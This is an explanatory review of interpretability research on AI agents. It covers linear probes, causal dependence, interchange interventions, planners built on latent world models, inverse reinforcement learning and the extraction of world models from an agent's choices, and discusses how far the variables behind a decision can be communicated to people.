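# Learned Variables in Agents' Decisions: Finding Them and Explaining Them to People

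## Agents, decisions and the variables inside them

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and repeatedly chooses actions that affect what happens next. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that books travel for its user. Most modern agents learn their behaviour from examples or by trial and error, so nobody specifies the variables their choices depend on. A robot arm may compute where a cup is, how much of the job remains, or which object its user meant, even though its code names none of these. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained systems work, try to find such variables. Some also hope that once people know the variables behind a decision, they can read off the agent's reasoning and report it to others in plain words.

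Suppose a robot stands at a table with a carton of milk and a can of soup, and someone types an instruction to pick up the milk. The robot's observation consists of the camera image, the positions of its joints and the typed sentence. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action, here a short arm movement. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual notation, in which a policy π either assigns one action to each state of the world, π(s) = a, or spreads probabilities over the possible actions, π(a|s). In reinforcement learning, the agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. The robot's camera shows only part of the state, since the carton may block its view of something else. Such a situation is called partially observable.

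In most recent robots, the policy is a large neural network. As the network processes an observation, each layer computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. Some agents also have a world model, which predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the agent's own actions. For example, a robot might predict the next few frames of video while it works out how to move.

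Deliberation is the internal process by which an agent forms, compares and selects possible actions. It differs from the policy, which specifies only what the agent does in each situation. This difference can be stated exactly in projective simulation, a design in which the agent decides by a random walk through a network of memories. *Interpreting Quantum Learning Models via Stochastic Processes* (2026) gives the probability of an action in this design as a sum over all the internal paths that lead to it from the current input. Many different sets of paths give the same sum, so two robots could behave identically at the table for months even if one matches the typed word to an object while the other recognises the table and repeats what it has always done there.

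Repetition of this kind is common. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four current robot policies by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. On physical robots, the policy π0.5 picked up the old object in 74.2% of trials and the new one in 5.8%. All four policies had succeeded in at least 98% of simulated trials on the same set of tasks with the usual instructions, so the problem was not visible in their success rates. The two policies that learn to predict video as well as actions were no better at switching.

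### Two meanings of "latent variable"

In statistics, a latent variable is a hidden cause in a probabilistic model, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built a toy world with three hidden causes, which are an object's mass, size and electric charge. Their agent receives one of 27 objects, labelled only with a number, and predicts the result of an experiment such as weighing the object or moving it past a compass. The three hidden causes determine every result, but the agent never receives them as inputs.

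Whether a variable is latent also depends on the observer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must answer a question about sunshine. If the agent has no measurements that bear on sunshine, then sunshine is latent for the agent, and it may be latent for the agent's developers too. The difficult case is when a variable is latent for the people questioning a capable agent, and the agent knows more about it than they do.

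Researchers who study neural networks often use "latent variable" to mean a quantity that a network's activations encode, rather than a quantity in the world, such as an object's mass. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each layer as having a "latent space" with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, so every input becomes a point in that space.

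A quantity encoded in a network can track a hidden cause of its data. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced jointly by five independent hidden processes. At each step they merged the five outputs into a single integer, and nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Tracking every combination of hidden states would require 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately would require 10. During training the activations settled into about 10 dimensions, and a linear regression recovered the predicted pattern for each process. An earlier paper, *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), had used the same kind of linear map on networks trained on data from a hidden process with a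 known structure.

In both experiments, the activations encoded the best estimate of the hidden state that the sequence so far allows, which can still be wrong. A network may also lack an estimate of a cause that matters, or compute something useful that corresponds to no cause anyone has named. The experimenters could check whether the activations matched the hidden state because they had built the hidden processes themselves. For a robot in a kitchen, nobody has the correct values to compare against.

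### Reading a quantity and changing it

The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space can represent a quantity, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more of the quantity the network represents. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an early example from lists of numbers that represent words. The step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", and this shared step is a direction for gender. Some quantities are represented by other shapes, and the survey includes language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral.

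A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to read a chosen variable from activations. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, used one to estimate how far a robot had got with its task. They collected activations from 300 successful runs and labelled each moment with the fraction of the run remaining, 1 − t/T, where t is the time elapsed and T the length of the run. They then fitted weights w and a constant b to bring w·z + b as close as possible to the label, where z is the activations at one layer. In a new run, estimated progress that lags well behind the normal schedule suggests that the robot is stuck. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of failures from successes, this warning signal scored 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six physical ones.

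A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. In Jiang and colleagues' robots, linear probes accurately recovered the newly requested object from the policies' activations, yet the policies mostly went on to grasp the old one. Lee and colleagues therefore treat forming a representation and using it as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

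Investigators test whether an agent uses a variable through an intervention, which means changing an internal value and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) reports that activating small groups of neurons aligned with ideas such as "up" and "slow" altered the height and speed of a robot's movements, in simulation and on a physical arm.

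Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and removing that information must hurt the network's performance. An investigator must also be able to cause a mistake by copying the information into the activations for an input that lacks the property, which should make the network more likely to treat the input as having it.

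### Understanding a system and telling someone else

Interpretability, in the narrower sense that matters for explanation, is whether an investigator can work out what the system does and why. Communicability is whether the investigator can pass on the findings in a form that another person understands and can use. Terminology in the field is inconsistent, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a widely known review of social science research on explanation, treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as equivalent. But understanding a system and explaining it to someone else involve different people. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes an analyst who makes sense of evidence from the system and then gives an account of it to a recipient, who has a different background and has to make sense of the account. The recipient may not understand it, and only a test on recipients can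 show whether they do.

An engineer might predict the table robot's mistakes rather well from a plot of its activations, but a warehouse worker would get nothing from the same plot. An explanation that is easy to follow but wrong about the network is probably more dangerous. The worker might be satisfied with "the robot took the soup because soup was the safer object to lift", even though this may have nothing to do with what happened inside the network. The 2017 review uses a separate term, justification, for an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it.

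Interpretability depends on the observer as well as the system. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define something as interpretable to the extent that what an observer sees reduces that observer's uncertainty about it or improves their predictions. By this definition, the same network can be interpretable to one person and opaque to another.

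A learned variable that is opaque to experts can become readable to the same experts when they change their question. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that looked for black and white stones in its activations were only 62% to 75% accurate, which might have suggested that the network had no simple representation of the board. Probes that looked for "my stones" and "your stones" reached 99%. The information had been there all along, but it was organised by whose stones they were, a distinction the investigators had not thought to try.

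How detailed an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that someone who wants to nudge a network's behaviour can use a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They still count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's, so matching the network's outputs is not enough.

### The claim and its five links

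Ried and colleagues argue that once investigators have located the variables for mass, size and charge in the toy agent's memory, it would be straightforward to add an automatic explanation generator. It could report, for instance, that the agent predicted a high reading on the scale because the object is heavy. They see this as a way to make an agent's deliberations "fully communicable, explicable and transparent". They also call their work a first step, and they neither built the generator nor tested such explanations on people. In its strong form, without that caution, the claim is that anyone who knows the variables on which a decision depends can read the agent's reasoning and report it.

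For that to be true of a given agent, five things have to hold.

1. The decision depends on the variable, so that a change in the variable would change the action. This is less simple than it sounds. The table robots mostly ignored which object the instruction named, yet when Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success on the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Any verdict on whether the robot depends on language needs a formal test that says which change counts.
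2. Investigators can recover the variable, either from the agent's behaviour or from its activations.
3. They can say how the agent uses the variable in deliberation. A robot may encode both the requested object and the familiar scene, and a list of the two does not tell anyone which will prevail when they conflict.
4. The variable translates into a concept that people already have or could learn.
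5. A person who hears the explanation understands it well enough to predict the agent's behaviour or correct its mistakes.

The toy agent makes several of these easy. It has three hidden variables with three values each, every experiment tests exactly one of them, and all three have names taught in school. Success with this agent shows that the chain can be assembled under good conditions, but it is weak evidence about a network that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

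People who expect the chain to hold more widely have different reasons. Researchers who study trained networks argue that a network that handles new cases well must have captured regularities in its data, so it contains real structure to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view and add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand what matters in the behaviour of such systems. They offer no argument for the conjecture and invite others to prove or refute it. Designers of readable agents prefer to build them with understandable variables from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it, predicts that a preference for compact theories will lead the system towards causal explanations much like those of human science. Some theorists expect different minds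 that model the same world to converge on the same concepts, and they look for mathematical conditions, such as those for "natural latents", that would guarantee this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves raise the possibility of "alien concepts", which matter to a machine's computation but which no human could ever grasp. They concede that if there are many of these, the whole project may fail. Asking the agent is difficult too, because developers cannot check answers about variables that are latent for them and so, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues, cannot give direct feedback on those answers during training. Lee and colleagues criticize the tools, because much published work assumes that variables lie along straight directions, often based on results from other networks, layers or variables. Where the assumption is false, a linear method may miss what a non-linear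 one would have found.

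## What it means for a decision to depend on a variable

We need to define "depend" before we can say whether the decisions of Jiang and colleagues' robots depended on their instructions. Researchers use the word when they can read a variable from an agent's activations, when knowing certain variables is enough to predict the action, or when changing a variable would change the action. A variable can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

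### Decodable, sufficient and causally used

Let s be the state, h(s) the agent's activations in that state, and v(s) the value of some variable. The variable is decodable if a probe g, fitted on some states, recovers it in new ones:

g(h(s)) ≈ v(s)

For a numerical variable, the usual score is R² = 1 − Σ(v − g)² / Σ(v − v̄)², where v̄ is the variable's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

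Sufficiency concerns the agent's behaviour and makes no reference to its activations. Let φ(s) be a description of the state that keeps some variables and drops the rest. The variables in φ are sufficient if any two states with the same description lead to the same action:

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies π(s) = π(s′)

The complete state is always sufficient, so the condition only becomes informative when φ leaves a lot out.

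For causal use, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition of causal dependence that carries over directly to agents. A variable V is causally used if there is some setting z of all the other variables, and two values v and v′ of V, such that

π(z, v) ≠ π(z, v′)

A single such case is enough, so the definition excludes only variables that never make a difference. By this standard, Jiang and colleagues' robots did use their instructions, since some changes of wording altered the robots' actions. A useful report must also include which values the investigator compared and how often the action changed. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show why the comparison matters. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have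 pecked at scarlet too.

### A key, a lock and a light

Suppose an agent goes to a door if it has a key or the door is unlocked, and otherwise stays where it is. It has a key half the time. The door is locked 80% of the time, whether or not the agent has a key. 90% of the time, a light on the wall is on if the agent has a key and off if it doesn't. The agent ignores the light.

The agent stays only when it has no key and the door is locked, which happens in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of cases. An observer who always guesses "go" is therefore right 60% of the time. An observer who knows only whether the agent has a key should guess "go" when it does and "stay" when it does not. These guesses are right in every case with a key and in 80% of cases without one, or 90% overall. An observer who watches only the light does almost as well. The agent goes 92% of the time when the light is on and stays 72% of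 the time when it is off, so this observer is right in 82% of cases.

When we flip one variable and hold the others fixed, the effect on the decision can depend on the values of the others. Whether the agent has a key matters only when the door is locked, and whether the door is locked matters only when the agent has no key.

| What the observer knows | Correct guesses | Actions that change if this alone flips |
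|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | n/a |
| The light | 82% | 0% |
| The lock | 60% | 50% |
| The key | 90% | 80% |
| The key and the lock | 100% | n/a |

Knowing the light's state improves the observer's guesses by 22 percentage points, but the light has no effect on the agent. Knowing only the lock's state does not improve the guesses, yet flipping the lock changes half of the agent's actions. Anyone who ranked the variables by how well they predict behaviour would therefore keep the light and discard the lock.

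The light can make a probe's results misleading in the same way. If a network encoded the light and nothing about the key, a probe trained to read the key would still be 90% accurate. And if the light matched the key every time, the light and the lock would be sufficient to predict the agent's decision in every situation that arose, even though the agent ignores the light. We could discover the mistake only by changing the light alone and seeing that the decision stayed the same.

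The key and the lock are sufficient, and the agent uses both, but naming them does not explain how the agent uses them. Of the 16 possible rules that turn two yes-or-no variables into "go" or "stay", 10 depend on both variables. The percentages in the table do not identify the agent's rule either. Suppose a second agent tests locks, so it goes to the door only if it has a key and the door is locked. Every number in the table is the same for this agent, provided that an observer who knows nothing now guesses "stay". But the two agents do opposite things at every unlocked door, so an explanation that distinguishes them must describe how the variables combine.

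### State abstraction

Reinforcement learning researchers have long studied sufficiency because they wanted agents to learn faster by ignoring irrelevant detail. A state abstraction is a function φ that maps many detailed states to one abstract state, so the agent treats them alike. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines each type of abstraction by a condition that any two states merged by φ must meet. In the door example, the condition might be that the same action is best in both states.

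Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, proposed a condition of this kind. They divide the state variables into a group X to keep and a group Y that might be safe to drop. Y is "policy irrelevant" at a state s if some single action a is optimal in every state s′ that agrees with s on X:

there is an a such that, for all such s′ and all actions a′, Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′)

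Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

They applied the idea to a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger in a five-by-five grid and drive to one of four destinations. Using a statistical test on the results of 25 separate training runs, they found that the destination was irrelevant while the passenger was waiting in the upper left corner. Once the passenger was in the taxi, the destination mattered everywhere except in four squares, where driving north is a good move whatever the destination. The taxi's decision therefore depends on the destination in some states but not in others, which a single list of variables for the whole task would not show.

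An agent may need more variables to learn a good policy than to follow it. Jong and Stone show this with a two-step task. At the first step, one action gives a larger immediate reward, while the other leads to a state with a better final reward. The best second action is the same in both states the agent can reach, so a finished policy does not need to distinguish them. But an agent that treats them as one state while learning can't detect that one is worth more, so it learns to choose the larger immediate reward.

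*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five types of abstraction that differ in how much they preserve. In one example, a grid world has four variables: a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. To preserve the value of every action under optimal play, their method needs both positions and the colour. To preserve only the best action and its value, it needs the two positions, and to preserve the best action alone, it needs just the horizontal position. An agent that plans with the horizontal position alone can end up with a suboptimal policy. The number of variables that matter is therefore three, two or one, depending on what an investigator wants to preserve. An agent that compares options by their value may have to track variables that can't be detected from a record of its final choices.

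These conditions describe the optimal policy for a task, which a trained agent may not follow. Investigators have to test a particular network to find out which variables it uses.

### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a way to test a complete hypothesis about how a network reaches its output. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. An investigator suspects that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. This hypothesis is a high-level causal model, a short program with its own variables, and the investigator has to guess which activations hold each variable.

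Suppose the hypothesis is that a location L₁ in the network holds x + y. The investigator runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and separately on (4, 5, 6). An interchange intervention then copies the activations at L₁ from the second run into the first and lets the first run continue. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network and the high-level model agree for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the location that stores z, then the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. This test is demanding because the high-level model predicts a specific new answer, whereas damaging L₁ would show only that the network's output depends on something there.

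The same paper includes a tiny network that shows what a probe would miss. Its three internal units compute x + y, x + y + z, and z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. A probe can read x + y and z perfectly from the first and third units, but swapping those units' values between runs does not change the output.

In larger networks a variable is usually spread over many neurons, so copying individual neurons would not isolate it. Distributed alignment search deals with this by learning a matrix W that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, a few of which hold the variable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap in a form equivalent to

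ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)·W·h₁ + D·W·h₂]

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, I is the identity matrix, and D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the variable's coordinates. The formula takes those coordinates from the second run and everything else from the first, then converts the result back into ordinary activations.

Real networks rarely match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the correct answer on all four possible inputs of a logic task but does not fully match the proposed model of how it computes those answers. Swapping each of two internal variables across the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 tests, and the network departs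 from the model in six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%.

A proposal can also score highly while omitting a variable that matters. Suppose someone proposes that the agent at the door goes through exactly when it has a key, and tests this by swapping the key's value between randomly chosen runs. The proposal fails only when "no key" is copied into a run where the door is unlocked, which happens 10% of the time. It scores 90% without mentioning the lock because the door is unlocked in few of the runs. More than one high-level model may also pass the same tests, so the variables themselves may not be unique.

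### What world models encode and planners do not use

Several papers from 2026 found the gap between decodable and used information in agents that plan with a learned world model. In most of these agents, an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and a predictor estimates the latent state that a sequence of actions would lead to. The planner generates hundreds of random action sequences and scores each by how close its predicted end state is to the latent state of a goal image. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats this many times. The agent carries out the resulting actions.

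In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained four working variants of the latent world model LeWorldModel on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block into a target position. The variants differed only in extra training objectives, such as inferring which action had led from one image to the next. Linear probes for the state, the action and the action needed to reach the goal worked about equally well on all four, with R² differing by at most 0.03. Yet the variants' success rates were 49.3%, 64.0%, 71.3% and 92.7%.

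The planner can choose a plan that misses the target even when a probe can read the block's position, largely because of how the planner measures distance. A probe can pick out the few directions that carry the block's position and give everything else a weight of zero. The planner uses the squared distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖² between the predicted end state ẑ and the goal z_g, which gives equal weight to all 192 numbers in the latent state. Suppose one plan puts the block exactly on target, but the other, irrelevant numbers in its end state differ from the goal's by a total distance of 3. A second plan misses the target by 2 and matches the goal on everything else. Their squared distances are 9 and 4, so the planner chooses the second plan.

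Wang and colleagues call the missing property decision-metric alignment. It holds if one plan has a lower latent cost than another exactly when it also has a lower cost in the real environment. To measure it, they ranked 64 random plans by each cost and computed the correlation between the rankings, averaged over 30 pairs of starts and goals. The average correlation was 0.280 for the weakest variant and between 0.410 and 0.420 for the other three. This difference fits the weakest variant's low success rate, but the correlations cannot explain why the other three variants' success rates ranged from 64.0% to 92.7%. The large spread in success rates was measured after only one pass through the training data. In the final comparison, the baseline succeeded 96% of the time and the best variant 98.7%. Each variant was trained only once.

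A more direct test keeps the network fixed and changes how the planner uses it. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, did this with LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, where an agent must move between two rooms joined by a door. A probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 0.99. But the latent distance between two positions stopped growing once they were about 80 units apart and began to shrink beyond about 120 units, so the planner could reduce the latent distance to the goal by moving away from it. The planner reached goals 100 steps away in 13 of 50 attempts.

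Singh then replaced the planner's cost function and left the encoder and predictor unchanged. The agent reached 44 of the 50 goals with a cost based on the position decoded by the probe, and 49 with a cost trained to estimate the number of steps between two images. The step-based cost tracked straight-line distance less accurately, but it was 24% higher for points on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant points in the same room. For planning, the difficulty of reaching a place matters more than its distance. On the weights released by the model's original developers, the cost based on decoded position raised success from 14% to 70%, while the step-based cost reached 34%. The experiment covers only one simple environment, but the evidence within it is strong because Singh changed only how the planner used information already in the model.

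A planner can lose a variable in two places: when it measures distance and when it predicts what an action will do. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested the second in three LeWorldModel networks on a simulated running animal. The animal's speed was readable from the encoded current state, with R² around 0.6. Vakalis then changed the action and compared the real effect on speed five steps later with the model's predicted effect. The predictions had R² between −6.33 and −3.36, much worse than assuming that the action made no difference. The predicted change in the latent state as a whole was in roughly the right direction, but the part that encoded speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and about twice as large. Five networks of another design, PreJEPA, also predicted effects imperfectly but did not fail this badly. On a second task, only one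 of three LeWorldModel networks failed this badly. Vakalis did not test whether the errors led to worse plans.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated the effects of prediction errors from those of the distance measure by scoring the same plans twice. The first score was the latent distance from the goal to the predicted outcome, and the second was the latent distance from the goal to the encoded image of the actual outcome. On PushT, the correlation with the real ranking of plans rose from 0.193 with predicted outcomes to 0.631 with actual ones. Prediction errors therefore caused much of the misranking, and the distance measure accounts for only part of what Wang and colleagues saw. On Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, the correlation rose from 0.464 to 0.975, so distance worked well once the outcome was right. On Cube,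 in which a robot moves a block, the correlation was near zero with both predicted and actual outcomes.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention shows what a network does in a state the investigator created, which the network may never enter by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens with almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves.

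Unnatural edits often do no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix M, and the edit adds a vector u with Mu = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. An edit is dangerous when it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The network may then produce the answer the investigator predicted, but by a route it doesn't normally use, so the result seems to confirm the investigator's hypothesis. An edit may also change behaviour in situations the investigator did not test. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim the edit is used to support. An unnatural edit can be good enough to show that a layer influences the output and still be misleading about how the layer works.

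Investigators can at least check how much their edits change a model's activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did so for the language model Gemma 3. The edited activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.99, and their lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, against a natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The edits changed the activations by about the same amount at every position in the text, but they affected the model's stated confidence at only one. General disruption would probably have affected it at other positions too. Direction and length are crude measures, though, and activations could pass both checks and still be unusual in a way that matters.

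Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error by hiding a real dependence. Jong and Stone point out that if a relevant variable appears twice in the state, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the two together are relevant. Suppose the agent at the door stores two copies of "I have a key" and goes if either copy is true or the door is unlocked. Erasing one copy never changes its action because the other remains, so an investigator who erases one copy at a time would wrongly conclude that its decision doesn't depend on having a key. But writing "I have a key" into one copy when the agent has no key makes it walk up to locked doors, which changes its action in 40% of all cases.

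*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". The study used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, to find features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the matching name, so the feature had a causal effect. But with 15 such features removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences.

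A backup may have taken over, or the name may have been encoded elsewhere all along, since the 15 items accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations. GPT-2 small does contain an attention head (a component that moves information between words) that earlier research had identified as a backup for this task. Either way, if removing a variable has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the network does not use it. Investigators can also insert a wrong value or remove several candidates together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Jong and Stone keep the number manageable by testing a larger set only when its parts have already looked irrelevant, which is when a duplicate could be masking a variable's effect.

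## Recovering variables from behaviour alone

Investigators often have no access to an agent's activations. A company may keep its model's weights private, and nobody can read the relevant variables from a driver's brain. Investigators can still record the situations the agent faced and the actions it chose, then try to work out what the agent is aiming for and what it expects its actions to do.

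### Inferring a reward from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that an agent's behaviour would maximise. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward with 360 million parameters, which reflects how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. A reward that reproduces travellers' choices can be good enough for recommending routes. Explaining those choices requires more evidence, because many different rewards would produce them and an explanation presents one as the actual reason.

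To see why, let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward r to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. This change is called potential shaping. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. (If the run ends, we take Φ to be zero at the end.) This remainder depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does, so the best policy stays the same.

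Suppose a delivery robot stands between two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, where it earns 10 for delivering a meal, and the right door leads to an office, where it earns 6 for delivering a letter. Either delivery ends the run, and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The robot goes left. Now let Φ be 20 in the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. The new reward is 20 for going through the left door and −10 for delivering the meal, which still adds up to 10, so the robot still goes left. But anyone who used this reward to explain the robot's behaviour would tell people that it likes the left door and dislikes delivering meals.

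The two rewards also predict different behaviour if the rooms swap places. Under the original reward, the robot should now go right, which earns 10, rather than left, which earns 6. An investigator using "20 for going through the left door" would expect it to go left, which earns 20 + 6 = 26, rather than right, which earns −10. The 20 was right for the left door only because of where that door used to lead. Rawat and Rust warn that rewards which fit the same behaviour equally well can diverge like this when the environment changes.

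Several papers examine how far the ambiguity extends. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents whose objective also favours varied choices. In a fixed environment, two rewards that produce the same behaviour in such an agent can differ only by shaping and by their values in situations the agent never reaches. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive number rescales the total reward of every run from a given start and shifts all those totals by the same amount. Requiring the reward to depend only on the current state and action narrows the options, but in most environments some shaping remains possible, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

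A trivial solution also fits the behaviour perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses that action. This reward is just the agent's choice probabilities in another form, so it doesn't explain them.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming the reward for one action in every state, which lets them calculate the rest. If their assumption is wrong, the calculated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the data perfectly. Watching the agent in a second environment is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. In the example, we would only need to see which door the robot chooses after the swap.

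### Separating goals from planning ability

The methods so far assume that the agent plans well or makes only random mistakes. But people make systematic mistakes, and in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the planner p turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), so someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and plan badly, or want to lose and plan well.

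For any policy π and any reward, some planner maps that reward to π. For example, a planner can output π whatever the reward is, which would describe a person with no preferences. Another pair that fits the same behaviour has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that maximises immediate reward. A third has the negative of that reward and a planner that minimises immediate reward. More data cannot rule these pairs out, because they fit even when the observer knows the policy perfectly.

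Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The three odd pairs need only a few more instructions than that, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases needs a longer program. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner barely changes the program's length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

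The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable one. But it shows that an observer needs assumptions about goals or planning that it can't get from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people presumably share such assumptions.

### Extracting a world model from choices

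When investigators know an agent's goal, they can infer from its behaviour what it expects its actions to do. Rawat and Rust mention research on professional tennis players. If we assume that servers want to win the game, we can infer from where they serve how they think each serve affects their chances.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind. A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The agent takes a goal as input and does not randomise. A goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For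 example, a sequence might be to eventually reach the kitchen and then switch on the dishwasher in the next step. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The extraction procedure offers the agent pairs of bets. Suppose a button opens a door with unknown probability p, and the robot will press it ten times. If the robot first moves left, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times, and if it first moves right, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times. The first move therefore shows which outcome is more likely. The investigator repeats the test for each r from 0 to 10. If p is 0.7, a perfect robot moves right for every r up to 6, since the chance of more than six openings is 65%. It moves left from r = 7 onwards, since the chance of at most seven is 62%. The value of r at which it switches to left is the median number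 of openings, here 7, which puts p near 7/10.

For an imperfect agent the switch is less precise, and the theorem bounds the error in the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, goals with 101 steps give an error of at most 0.1, and goals with 10,001 steps give at most 0.01. For nearly perfect agents the error shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n. The bound is less useful for rare events, since an error of 0.01 is large for something that happens once in a thousand tries.

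Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. The result requires goals with several steps. An agent that pursues only goals about the next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

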